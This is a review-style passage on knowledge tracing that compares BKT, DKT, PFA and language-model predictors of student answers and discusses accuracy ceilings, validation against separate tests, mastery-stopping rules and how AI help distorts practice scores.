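The first DKT paper reported an AUC 25 percent higher than the best previous result on ASSISTments data. Khajah and colleagues suggested four patterns that the network was picking up and BKT missed: recent answers matter more than old ones, the order of practice matters, some skills resemble each other, and some pupils are better than others across skills. Consistent with the last explanation, a pupil's average success on the skills studied so far had a correlation of 0.39 with success on the next skill, whatever the skills were.

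Khajah and colleagues then extended BKT to use these patterns. They allowed for forgetting, grouped similar exercises into one skill and included an overall ability for each pupil. The extended model's predictions were about as accurate as DKT's, and they concluded that the network's advantage did not come from discovering new representations of knowledge. However, *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) points out that when a model regroups the exercises, the skills it tracks are machine-generated and a teacher may not be able to interpret them.

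Faulty data had also raised the scores. The 2009 ASSISTments dataset contains duplicated rows, which inflate every model's AUC, so Kostanian and Beklaryan removed them before their own tests. If a quarter of the rows are copies of the row before, a model that predicts 70 percent of the new answers correctly can reach 77.5 percent by repeating the previous answer for each copy. A question that tests two skills can leak its answer in a similar way if the log lists it once under each skill. DKT reads both rows in sequence and can copy the first answer into the second prediction. Because BKT models each skill separately, it can't do this, so the leak also exaggerates the difference between the two models.

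Without the duplicates, DKT had an AUC of 0.758 on the 2009 data. On the 2017 ASSISTments data, Kostanian and Beklaryan measured 0.697 for DKT and 0.627 for BKT, a gain of about 11 percent. Sarsa and colleagues rebuilt the main deep models from their published descriptions and ran them on seven datasets. They also found that these models usually beat older ones, though not always and often not by much. Some of their scores didn't match those in earlier papers. Random starting values and even hardware can shift the results, which matters when a new model's reported lead is only a few thousandths.

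Zhang and colleagues found where most of the remaining advantage lies by calculating the AUC separately for a pupil's first answer on a skill, second answer and so on. They used ASSISTments records from 2019 to 2024, with 4,743 pupils and 390,509 answers on four skills. Alongside BKT and DKT, they tested performance factors analysis (PFA), which counts a pupil's earlier right and wrong answers on a skill and uses a logistic curve to turn the counts into a probability that the next answer will be right.

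| Answer on the skill | BKT | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.635 |
| Second | 0.659 | 0.657 | 0.698 |
| Third | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.717 |
| Fifth | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.738 |
| Eighth | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.760 |

At a pupil's first answer on a skill, BKT and PFA have no earlier answers on that skill to use, so they do no better than chance. DKT does better because it uses the pupil's work on other skills, but by the eighth answer its lead over BKT is only 0.019. The early lead is useful for a tutor choosing a pupil's first exercise on a new topic, but much of it probably comes from capturing the general ability that Khajah and colleagues had identified.

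### The Eedi comparison

Large language models can also make these predictions. They can use the text of a question, which DKT represents only as a number. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on records from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. For each of the 1,600 students in the test set, each model received the first ten answers and then predicted the next forty, one at a time, for 64,000 predictions in all. Students answered 66.5 percent of these questions correctly.

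The specialised models were DKT, SAKT and SemKT. The researchers designed SemKT themselves, and it uses the text of questions and of common misconceptions. They trained all three on 512,000 answers from 12,800 other students. The general models received the record in a prompt and had to reply "Yes" or "No". The researchers also tested one of these, Llama-1B, after further training (fine-tuning) on the platform's data. The table gives each model's accuracy, F1 score, time per student and estimated yearly cost for forty predictions for each of 100,000 students.

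| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per student | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemKT | 72.8% | 0.674 | 0.23 | $1.73 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | 0.669 | 0.10 | $0.75 |
| DKT | 71.8% | 0.650 | 0.09 | $0.68 |
| Llama-1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.592 | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 | 128 | $1,230 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 0.533 | 3,299 | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 0.579 | 3.1 | $2,322 |
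| Llama-1B | 33.5% | 0.251 | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Base rate | 66.5% | 0.400 | – | – |

F1 here is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of answers of that kind that the model correctly identified, FP is the number it wrongly labeled as that kind, and FN is the number it missed. Always predicting "right" earns 0.80 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its F1 is 0.40. GPT-4o mini had a higher F1 than that because it predicted some mistakes, but it predicted too many, so its accuracy was much lower. Its prompt didn't include the fact that two-thirds of answers are right. Since the models replied only "Yes" or "No", the study couldn't calculate an AUC, which would have shown whether they still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones.

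Llama-1B's score of 33.5 percent is a poor measure of its judgement, because the model often didn't follow the required format and the researchers counted those replies as predictions of a wrong answer. Its accuracy and F1 are the same as those of a program that always predicts "wrong".

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe their baseline as the average success rate of each question, but its scores match those of always predicting "right". A baseline that used each question's success rate would predict "wrong" for the hard ones and probably do better than 66.5 percent. The specialised models' training data contained that information, with an average of about 120 answers for each of 4,252 questions. Some of the models' six-point lead over the base rate must therefore come from information about which questions are hard, though the study doesn't show how much.

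Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculate that the specialised models are 615 to 12,400 times cheaper, but even the most expensive model would cost only about 25 cents per student per year. They ran the open models one prediction at a time on a small computer without a graphics processor, which makes those models look especially slow. They extrapolated Gemini's cost from 200 students.

Three of the four authors work for Eedi, and SemKT is their own model. This matters less because SAKT, a published design from elsewhere, did almost as well. The more serious limit is that the general models were all small and dated from 2024 or 2025, so the evidence doesn't support a claim as broad as the title's, that specialised models "outperform LLMs". The fine-tuned Llama-1B came within a point of DKT, which suggests that training on data from this platform's students mattered more than the type of model.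 *Next Token Knowledge Tracing* (Norris, Gal and Bulathwela, 2025) takes the same approach. It 
puts a student's history and the questions into one text and trains a language model to continue it, so that predicting an answer becomes predicting the next word.

### Larger and newer language models

Worden and colleagues tested four larger open-weight models on the records of 500 ASSISTments pupils. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly predicted whether a pupil's answer would be right or wrong for 56.2 percent of about 27,700 answers, with an AUC of 0.559. Always predicting "right" would have scored 51.3 percent. Llama-3.3-70B usually predicted that pupils would answer correctly. It identified 85.4 percent of the right answers but only 12.6 percent of the wrong ones, so a tutor that relied on it would miss most of the pupils who were about to answer wrongly.

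These scores aren't comparable with Eedi's, because the test was much harder. From each run of ten problems, Worden and colleagues picked the first one the pupil got right and the first one they got wrong. Strong and weak pupils alike therefore contributed nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. Knowing a pupil's general level was almost no help, so a model had to predict which problems that pupil would miss.

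The four models also tried to predict the exact answer a pupil would give, and were right in 35.5 to 44.3 percent of cases. About 51 percent of the pupils' answers were correct, so a model would have done better by always repeating the correct answer, which was included in the prompt.

Language models have done better where there was little data to train a specialised model. *ConceptKT* (Kang, Tang and Yen, 2026) used 4,048 worked solutions by six university students, and the language models were given the students' working. The best of them, Llama-4, predicted 73.9 percent of 405 later answers correctly when given up to thirty of a student's earlier answers on similar questions, and 68.8 percent when given the student's whole history. DKT, trained on only those six students, scored 64.8 percent. But the students got 75.4 percent of all the questions right, so if the 405 later answers resembled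 the rest, always predicting "right" would have beaten every model. When the language models had to name the concepts a student would lack, the best F1 score was 17.4 percent.

Results for newer models come from related tasks. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), language models played students. Real students averaged 68.7 percent, while stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, approached 98 percent and imitated the students worse than weaker models did. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the students'. *PeerMathDial* (2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict what kind of remark a pupil would make next in a group discussion. They matched the real pupil only 16 to 20 percent of the time, though perfect agreement isn't possible because several kinds of remark may be reasonable at any point.

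None of these experiments used the strongest models available in December 2026. Greater skill at mathematics doesn't by itself seem to help models anticipate students' mistakes, and in the simulation study it made them worse at it. But the models in that study had only a short description of the students they were imitating. A strong model with a long history of a student's answers and some training on other students' answers could do much better. Nobody has yet published a comparison that tests this on a standard benchmark.

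### Forecasts from tutoring dialogue

In a conversation with a tutor, each question the tutor asks can serve as a test item and each reply as an answer. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, built a model for this setting on Llama-3.1-8B. It makes two estimates before each reply:

- For the student's ability, a prompt with the original problem and the dialogue so far asks for a one-word judgement. The program takes the raw score that the language model gives to "GOOD" and subtracts the score for "BAD".
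- For the difficulty of the tutor's next question, a second prompt adds that question, and the program subtracts the score for "EASY" from the score for "HARD".

The two estimates go into the Rasch model, along with a learned number, α, that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. The larger α is, the more sharply the chance of a right reply changes with that gap. With α at 1, an ability of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.3 give a chance of 0.62. If the tutor's next question has a difficulty of 1.3 and the student's ability stays the same, the chance falls to 0.38. Training then adjusts the language model so that these chances fit students' real replies.

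On 393 conversations between Eedi students and human tutors, the model had an AUC of 0.653 and an accuracy of 64.3 percent. DKT, which uses only skill labels and marks, had an AUC of 0.547, and SAINT and AKT, two attention-based models, did no better. On a second dataset, the new model had an AUC of 0.766 and DKT 0.631, but GPT-3.5 simulated the students in that dataset. An earlier language-model method without a difficulty estimate had AUCs of 0.649 and 0.760 on the two datasets, so nearly all the gain over DKT comes from using the conversation text rather than from modelling difficulty. In both datasets, a language model decided which replies counted as correct, so the scores partly measure agreement with that language model's marking.

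Huang and colleagues value the difficulty estimate mainly because it makes the predictions interpretable. Across skills, it had a moderate correlation of 0.368 with the share of wrong replies. The ability estimate is harder to check. In one conversation they give as an example, it rises from 0.224 to 0.628 while the student gets four out of five replies wrong. They suggest that the student was learning gradually with the tutor's help, which may be true. But the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so every prediction would be identical if ability stayed level while the questions became easier by the same amount. Both estimates draw on the dialogue so far, so the replies alone can't show which explanation is right.

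### Ceilings on prediction

Guesses and slips prevent any model's AUC from coming close to 1, so 0.75 is better than it sounds. In the first section's example, where half the class had the skill, knowing exactly which half gave an accuracy of 82.5 percent and an AUC of 0.85. With two-option questions (G = 0.50) and S = 0.10, the same knowledge gives an accuracy of 70 percent and an AUC of 0.74.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, DKT predicted answers better on fill-in questions (AUC 0.808) than on multiple-choice questions (0.695). Guessing may partly explain the gap, since pupils can guess more easily from a list, but the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways.

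Whether the Eedi models are near their ceiling depends on the students' guess and slip rates, which nobody knows. Different pairs of rates could produce the observed 66.5 percent success rate. If the guess rate was 0.25, as four options would suggest, and the slip rate was 0.10, perfect knowledge of who had each skill would predict about 85 percent of answers, and the best model's 72.8 percent would be well below that ceiling. If the guess rate was 0.40 and the slip rate 0.15, the ceiling would be about 75 percent, and the best models would have almost reached it.

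Kang and colleagues' data allow a more direct estimate, because experts looked at the students' working and classified each error. Careless mistakes, including slips in calculation and unfinished answers, made up 13.2 percent of all answers, and gaps in understanding made up 11.4 percent. A model that identified every gap but couldn't predict careless mistakes would therefore be right about 87 percent of the time. To reach that accuracy, it would also have to distinguish past careless mistakes from gaps, and Kang and colleagues report that careless errors in a student's history led the models to infer gaps that weren't there.

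Beck and Xiong (2013), in *Limits to accuracy*, had noticed that many promising ideas improved predictions of students' answers only in the third decimal place. To find the limit, they gave prediction programs some information about students' future answers, which no real tutor has, and measured how much the predictions improved. A model of the same kind without that information shouldn't be able to predict more accurately.

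Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *Towards a model-free estimate of the limits to student modeling accuracy*, estimated the limit on prediction accuracy without using a learner model. They found the success probabilities that best fit each student's complete sequence of answers, requiring only that the probability never fall with practice. For the sequence wrong, right, wrong, right, right, the best fit is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so even when the whole sequence is known, the second and third answers are predicted no better than chance. Fitting to known answers makes the limit too generous because it treats luck as predictable, but ruling out any decline also makes it too strict, because students do forget.

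In one of Kostanian and Beklaryan's simulations of students, a model with the true parameters had an AUC of only 0.720, and their fitted model reached 0.717. A model can therefore describe how students learn almost perfectly and still have a low AUC.

### A good forecast with a wrong account

Conversely, different accounts of what a pupil knows can lead to nearly the same predictions, as the three parameter sets in the previous section did for class averages. We then can't choose between the accounts by how well they predict the next answer.

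DKT predicts answers, not mastery, so *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* had to convert DKT's predictions into estimates for named skills before comparing them with a test taken after the course. Much of DKT's advantage also comes from predicting a pupil's first answer on a skill. A prediction of 0.8 on a first fractions problem may reflect only that the pupil usually does well. The forecast is reasonable, but a teacher would be mistaken to take it as evidence that the pupil knows fractions.

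Platforms also determine which answers there are to predict, because they choose the questions. Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek, in *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, point out a feedback loop between learner models and the data used to judge them. If a tutor gives only easy questions to pupils its model rates as weak, the log contains few answers that could show the rating to be wrong.

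A model that predicted marks perfectly would still miss the misunderstandings of a pupil like Benny if his course tested only multiplication. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) compared how well models judge students' answers with how well they judge students' understanding, using the reasoning students gave. Two small language models trained on Eedi data separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly but detected fewer than 58 percent of the misconceptions behind right answers. Gemini 3 Flash detected 83.6 percent of them and accepted 94 percent of the sound reasoning. All of these models could read the students' explanations, whereas a standard benchmark records only that the answers were right and gives full credit to a model that predicts them.

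## Checking estimates against separate tests, teachers and self-ratings

A teacher who reads a learner model's report wants to know what pupils can do without the software. A separate test, whose answers are never given to the model, checks this directly. BKT's designers ran this check early on. By 2019 there were dozens of papers on DKT and its successors, but *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* could find none that included such a check.

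### The first tests of BKT

The early studies used a tutoring program that taught college students to write short programs in the language Lisp. The tutor treated programming as a set of small rules and used BKT to track how well students knew each one. In every section, students did a few required problems, then extra ones until the estimate for each rule passed 0.95. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) reports a 1995 study in which 25 students worked through five sections and took three tests, on problems like the tutor's but without its help.

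| | Actual average | Predicted average | Correlation across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 88% | 94% | 0.24 |
| Test 2 | 81% | 89% | 0.36 |
| Test 3 | 81% | 86% | 0.66 |

The last column shows the correlation between students' predicted and actual scores. The model's predictions of the class average were fairly close but always too high, and it was much worse at predicting which students would score highest. With so few students, only the third correlation was clearly distinguishable from chance.

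The practice rule is part of the problem. Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, point out that if every student has to practise until the model's estimate passes 0.95 on every rule, the model predicts nearly the same score for everyone. Their 20 students practised to that standard before the second test, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.31. Before the third test, the last section had a fixed set of exercises with no extra practice, and the correlation was 0.81.

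Students still differed in what they knew after the model had classified them all as having mastered the material. Their error rates in the tutor correlated at −0.63 with their scores on the second test, twice as strongly as the model's estimates did. Error rates therefore identified the weaker students better, even though this version of BKT adjusted its parameters for each student.

Corbett and colleagues concluded that the overestimates arose because some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For instance, the screen showed a "skill meter" that ticked off each mastered rule, so a student could simply choose whichever operation had no tick yet. The tutor also stopped setting exercises on mastered rules, which left fewer kinds of exercise in each section and made the next step easier to guess. Low effort on the test seemed an unlikely cause, because students who fell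 short of their predicted scores spent longer on it. Forgetting also seemed unlikely, because rules learned long before the test caused no more trouble than recent ones.

Two further results support this explanation. The less a student knew about the facts behind the rules, the more the model overestimated the student's score (a correlation of −0.63). The researchers then gave one group extra feedback on those facts while they practised. Both groups needed about 39 problems to reach 0.95, so their records of mastery looked alike. However, the group with the extra feedback averaged 96 percent on the test, while the other group averaged 86 percent.

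### Newer models on the same kind of test

*Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* compared four models on 598 American sixth-graders, who practised decimals for several days and then took a 43-question test. The researchers estimated each pupil's knowledge of a skill by averaging a model's predictions over all the questions the pupil had attempted on that skill. They did this for two neural networks, DKT and DKVMN, and for two older models, BKT and PFA, which also produce their own final estimates. The table gives each estimate's correlation with test scores.

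| Estimate | Ordering | Number line | Sequences | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, final estimate | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, averaged predictions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| PFA, final estimate | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PFA, averaged predictions | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| DKT, averaged predictions | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, averaged predictions | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

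Averaging mattered more than the choice of model, and with it even the simple PFA nearly matched the neural networks. A final estimate doesn't show how a pupil got there, so a pupil who struggled for thirty questions can end with the same number as one who never made a mistake. The average reflects that difference, much as the error count did in the Lisp studies.

In *How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out...*, Baker, Scruggs and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten algorithms and 500 pupils who had played a game about decimals. Logistic knowledge tracing did best overall. It is a regression that allows for the difficulty of each question and gives more weight to recent answers. Its estimates had correlations with the test of 0.43 to 0.63 across five skills, compared with 0.17 to 0.56 for BKT's own estimate. Its lead over DKVMN was narrow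 and may not mean much, because one of the researchers built the winning model and they considered their data unsuitable for significance tests.

Their results also include a simpler measure, the percentage of first attempts that a pupil got right. It did better than BKT's estimate on all five skills and better than DKT's averages on four. Anyone claiming that a learner model has detected knowledge should first show that it beats this percentage.

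A model can also rank pupils well and still misjudge their level badly. PFA's final estimates for addition had a correlation of 0.50 with the test, close to the best. But nearly all of PFA's final estimates were above 0.99 or below 0.01, so its typical error on addition was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for the logistic model.

Some of the correlations are probably low because the tests are unreliable. The pupils in the first decimals study answered only four questions on sequences, and a score out of four depends heavily on luck. If half the variation in a test's scores is noise, even a perfect measure of knowledge can't be expected to correlate with those scores above about 0.71.

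The model that best predicts a student's next answer in a tutor may not best predict their score on a separate test. *Ensembling Predictions of Student Knowledge within Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Baker, Pardos and colleagues, 2011) compared nine models on data from 76 undergraduates who used a genetics tutor. A version of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) fitted to only the 15 most recent answers per skill was mediocre at predicting answers inside the tutor, but its estimates had the highest correlation with paper test scores, 0.565. Combinations of several models did about as well as the best single model inside the tutor and slightly worse on the paper test. The differences were small, and ordinary BKT had a correlation of about 0.55 with the paper test.

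### Transfer and delay

All of those tests used the kind of problem that the students had practised. In *Towards predicting future transfer of learning*, Baker, Gowda and Corbett (2011) gave a harder transfer test to 71 students who used the same genetics tutor. The students had learned a standard method for working out the order of three genes on a chromosome. The transfer test included one problem on which that method failed and another that involved four genes. BKT's estimates correlated with scores on an ordinary test at 0.535 and with scores on the transfer test at 0.353.

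The researchers then tried to predict transfer from how students had behaved. Three habits proved useful:

- making errors on poorly known skills without asking for help, which went with worse transfer
- rushing on after a message that explained a mistake, which also went with worse transfer
- acting very fast without abusing the hints, which went with better transfer, perhaps because the skill had become automatic.

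A model built from these habits reached a correlation of 0.416. That gain is too small to rely on with 71 students, particularly as the researchers chose the habits and tuned the time limits on the same group. The advantage was larger when the models used only the first fifth of each student's record: a version of the behaviour model had a correlation of 0.463 with the transfer test, compared with 0.254 for BKT. *Automatically Detecting a Student's Preparation for Future Learning*, by the same three researchers, also found that students' use of help was the key to predicting how well they would learn new, related material.

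There is much less evidence on lasting knowledge. The pupils who played the decimals game and the genetics students took delayed tests, but neither analysis compared the models' estimates with the results. These correlations are therefore little evidence of what a learner will still know a month later.

### When to stop practice

Tutoring systems use their estimates mainly to decide when a pupil may move on, usually once the estimated probability that the pupil knows the skill reaches 0.95. This rule can let a pupil move on without having learned the skill, which causes trouble when later topics build on it, or it can keep a pupil practising a skill they have already learned. Raising the cutoff makes the first error less common and the second more common.

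Even a correct model makes both kinds of error. Slater and Baker simulated 5,000 students, so they knew exactly when each one learned the skill. They gave BKT the true parameters and allowed for the few right answers it always needs to reach 0.95. Its estimate of when a student learned the skill was still typically off by about 1.4 questions. A badly wrong value for initial knowledge hardly changed this error. Setting the guess rate at 0.01 when it was really 0.10 doubled the error to 2.9 questions, because the model then treated almost every lucky guess as proof that the student knew the skill.

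Commercial systems apply the rule on a large scale. In *Targeting Design-Loop Adaptivity*, Fancsali, Li and colleagues analysed the work of 252,036 pupils who used MATHia, an American mathematics tutor, in the 2018–19 school year. MATHia sets a maximum number of problems for each topic, moves pupils on when they reach it, and alerts the teacher. On the median topic, 4.3 percent of pupils moved on in this way without mastering every skill, and on the worst topic 77.7 percent did. Those figures count only pupils whom the model rated as short of mastery, so they leave out pupils who were passed by mistake.

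Slow learners are more likely than fast learners to be passed by mistake. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, with a 5 percent chance of acquiring a skill at each question, and fast learners, with a 30 percent chance. They fitted one BKT model to a mixture of the two, as a school system would, and its learning rate was 9.6 percent. The model therefore raised its estimate after every question by about twice as much as it should have for a slow learner. Of the slow learners it classified as having mastered the skill, 5.5 percent lacked it, compared with 0.3 percent of the fast learners.

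With a separate, correct model for each group, the figures became 3.0 and 2.0 percent. But in practice a tutor doesn't have the correct model for each pupil, and simpler rules can be worse. Some platforms have passed anyone who gets three answers right in a row. In the simulation, this rule passed 10.3 percent of slow learners and 0.9 percent of fast learners without the skill. A pupil who gets half the questions right will get three in a row after 14 questions on average, and slow learners answer more questions before they learn the skill, so they have more chances of a lucky run. Requiring five in a row cut the figures to 0.4 and 0.02 percent, but it gave each pupil who did learn about ten unnecessary questions.

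The second simulation is more worrying because separate models didn't help. Its pupils learned gradually, while BKT treats a skill as either learned or not. BKT could fit these pupils only with a slip rate above 40 percent. When they reached BKT's threshold for mastery, slow learners were getting 49 percent of questions right and fast learners 60 percent. Fitting a separate BKT model to each group lowered those scores to 45 and 56 percent, so both groups finished knowing less and the gap stayed at 11 points. A model designed for gradual learning, with mastery set at 95 percent right answers, brought both groups to about 96 percent.

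Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome fair if both groups reach the same level, however long it takes. Someone who cared as much about pupils' time might object to their preferred model. When they tried it on all-or-nothing learners, almost all of them learned the skill, but slow learners did about 19 unnecessary questions and fast learners about 10.

The learners were simulated, so the size of these gaps in real classrooms is uncertain, but there are signs of them among real students. BKT's designers noticed in the 1990s that students who made many errors got less extra practice than they needed, while those who made few got more than they needed. Khan Academy, an online learning platform, found something similar with a rule of ten right answers in a row. Pupils who took longer to get ten in a row were more likely to get the next question wrong.

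### Help that looks like knowledge

A learner model assumes that the answers in a pupil's record are the pupil's own. With a guess rate of 0.30 and a slip rate of 0.05, as in the first section's example, each right answer multiplies the odds that the pupil has the skill by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If pupils without the skill can get help that makes them right 95 percent of the time, they answer correctly as often as pupils who have it, so the correct multiplier is 1. A model that still uses 3.2 will pass a pupil without the skill after three right answers obtained with help.

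Tutoring programs can account for the help they give when estimating what a pupil knows. MATHia records a request for a hint as a wrong answer. This stops pupils from earning mastery with hints, but it also marks down a careful pupil who only wanted to check. Some pupils game the system, exploiting features such as hints to get through the problems without trying to learn. The designers of the Lisp tutor's successors often made the last hint in the school versions stop short of the answer, so that pupils would have to ask the teacher instead of copying it.

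Outside help does not appear in a tutoring system's records. Students worked alone in the university studies, but pupils in school computer rooms helped those sitting next to them. Corbett and colleagues accepted that this help could be good for learning but make knowledge tracing less valid, and they ran their studies of the model's accuracy at the university. A chatbot on a phone is far more capable than a classmate, and pupils can also use it at home.

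Two experiments show how much people's performance while practising with AI can differ from what they know. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in late 2023. After a lesson, pupils practised mathematics with only their notes and textbook, with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 that had the solutions and common mistakes in its instructions and gave hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without help.

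Pupils with the plain chat interface scored 48 percent higher in practice than pupils who had only their books, but 17 percent lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. A learner model based only on practice scores would have rated both AI groups well ahead, although neither had learned more. Even a design that does not harm learning, like the hint-giving version, can make practice scores a poor measure of it.

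In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found the same thing among adults. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was about three-quarters of the usual spread of scores (an effect size of 0.74). The assisted group finished slightly sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

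Developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it wrote, scored much better than those who handed over the work. But the developers chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more curious to begin with. Finished code is therefore weak evidence of what its author knows unless one also knows how the author made it. Both experiments tested people soon after practice, so they don't show whether the gaps would last.

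### Teachers and tutors as a yardstick

These correlations are easier to judge when compared with those for teachers, who also estimate what people know. *Teacher-Based Judgments of Academic Achievement* (Hoge and Coladarci, 1989) reviewed 16 studies that compared teachers' judgements of their pupils with the pupils' test scores, and found a median correlation of 0.66. A larger meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement* (Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, 2012), covered 75 studies and found an average correlation of 0.63, with wide variation between studies.

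That is near the top of the range for the learner models, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Teachers had usually known their pupils for months and often judged a whole subject, which is easier to rank people on than a single skill, whereas the models had a few days of answers about decimals or genetics. None of these studies gave teachers and a program the same evidence about the same pupils and asked both to predict the same test. A fair comparison would do this, and would compare levels as well as rankings.

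Ranking pupils is also a different skill from seeing what is wrong with their thinking. Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004), in *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?*, studied tutors who taught the human circulatory system one to one. The tutors could judge to some extent how much of the correct account a student had grasped, but they were very poor at recognising the student's mistaken account. The same was true of Benny's teacher. So when researchers treat a teacher's or tutor's label as the truth, they have a reasonable guide to which students are ahead but a weak guide to their misconceptions.

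### Asking people what they know

Self-ratings are the easiest substitute for a test, but among the weakest. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their measured performance. That is less than half the correlation for teachers judging pupils, though the abilities ranged well beyond school knowledge, and people rate themselves more accurately when the question is specific and familiar.

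People especially overrate their understanding of how things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a full explanation of how each one works, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for facts such as capital cities and for procedures such as cooking a dish. People can usually tell whether they know a country's capital by trying to name it. But they mistake being able to use a zip and picture its parts for understanding how it works, until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

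AI help may strengthen the illusion. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who had used the plain chat interface did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less than the others.

This limits what researchers can conclude when they treat self-ratings as the truth, as Watanabe and Ishimaru did with their workplace messages. Suppose self-ratings correlate with test scores at 0.3. A program that reproduced every self-rating perfectly would correlate with the test scores at only 0.3. If a program instead predicted every test score perfectly, it would look poor in such a study, because its predictions would correlate with the self-ratings at only 0.3.

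Intermediate correlations leave a wide range of possibilities. If a program's estimates correlate with self-ratings at 0.6, and self-ratings correlate with the test at 0.3, the correlation between the estimates and the test could lie anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, but that is right only if the program has no information about test performance beyond what the self-ratings contain. A program that reads what people write may well have such information, or it may pick up the same confidence that inflated the ratings. Finding out which requires testing at least some of the participants. Where a test is impractical, asking people to write an explanation before they rate themselves would at least remove some of their illusion of understanding.

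## Language models judging a person's knowledge from what they write

Learner models need marked answers, which people rarely give a chat assistant. They write a question and a few follow-ups, or sometimes years of messages. A language model can use either to estimate how much the writer knows. Researchers have checked such estimates against self-ratings, a knowledge test and knowledge levels that the researchers assigned.

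### What a single question can show

Two people can ask the same question and need different answers. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) gives the example of people who want to learn about tariffs and sanctions. An economics student may understand trade theory but not how governments use sanctions in foreign policy. A business owner may know tariff schedules well but none of the theory.

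Technical vocabulary seems to be a useful but imperfect sign of what a person knows. *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that scores each message in a computer-support chat from 1 to 5 for expertise. In the paper's example, a question about decrypting ".locky files encrypted by ransomware" scores 5, and a complaint that a PC "wants money to free my locked files" scores 2. The first writer probably knows more, but a novice could copy ".locky" from the screen, because this ransomware adds it to the end of file names.

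Copying technical terms matters most when experts are rare. Suppose one asker in ten is an expert, and 80 percent of experts use technical terms but only 5 percent of other people do. A question with such terms then comes from an expert with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 0.64. If copying raises the 5 percent to 30 percent, the probability falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or 0.23. The question alone doesn't show which case applies. Plain wording is also weak evidence that the asker isn't an expert, because experts often simplify a question to save time.

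Earlier conversations help a model judge what someone knows only if they were about the same subject. Years of difficult programming questions are weak evidence of whether someone understands mortgages. People also tend to ask about what they don't know, so even experts' questions can make them seem less knowledgeable than they are.

### Seven years of workplace messages

Watanabe and Ishimaru gave language models far more to read, using 27,188 messages written between April 2017 and November 2024 on one company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The 27 people in the evaluation had each written between 3 and 10,819 messages, with a median of 208.

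Each model read the channels a person belonged to and listed the tools, methods and concepts that came up. It scored each item 2 for strong evidence that the person knew it, 1 for some evidence or 0 for too little. The researchers averaged these scores across channels. Participants then saw the items, but not the models' estimates, and rated their own understanding of each from 0 to 100.

Half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates fell within 15 points of the self-rating, and its average error was 21 points. The average error was 22.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 28.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 33 each for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o.

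The study doesn't compare the models with a baseline that guesses the same number every time. If participants had used the whole scale evenly, always guessing 50 would have missed by about 26 points, which is slightly better than both Claude models and much better than the GPT models. But the real ratings may have been spread differently, so we can't tell whether even the best model inferred much about individuals.

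The models also rated the strength of the evidence that a person knew something, while participants rated how well they understood it. Strong evidence that someone knows a little Python would get the top level from a model, but that person might honestly rate their understanding at 30. A model's 0 meant too little evidence, but the scoring treated it as no knowledge. Some of the difference between model families may come from how readily each used the top and bottom levels.

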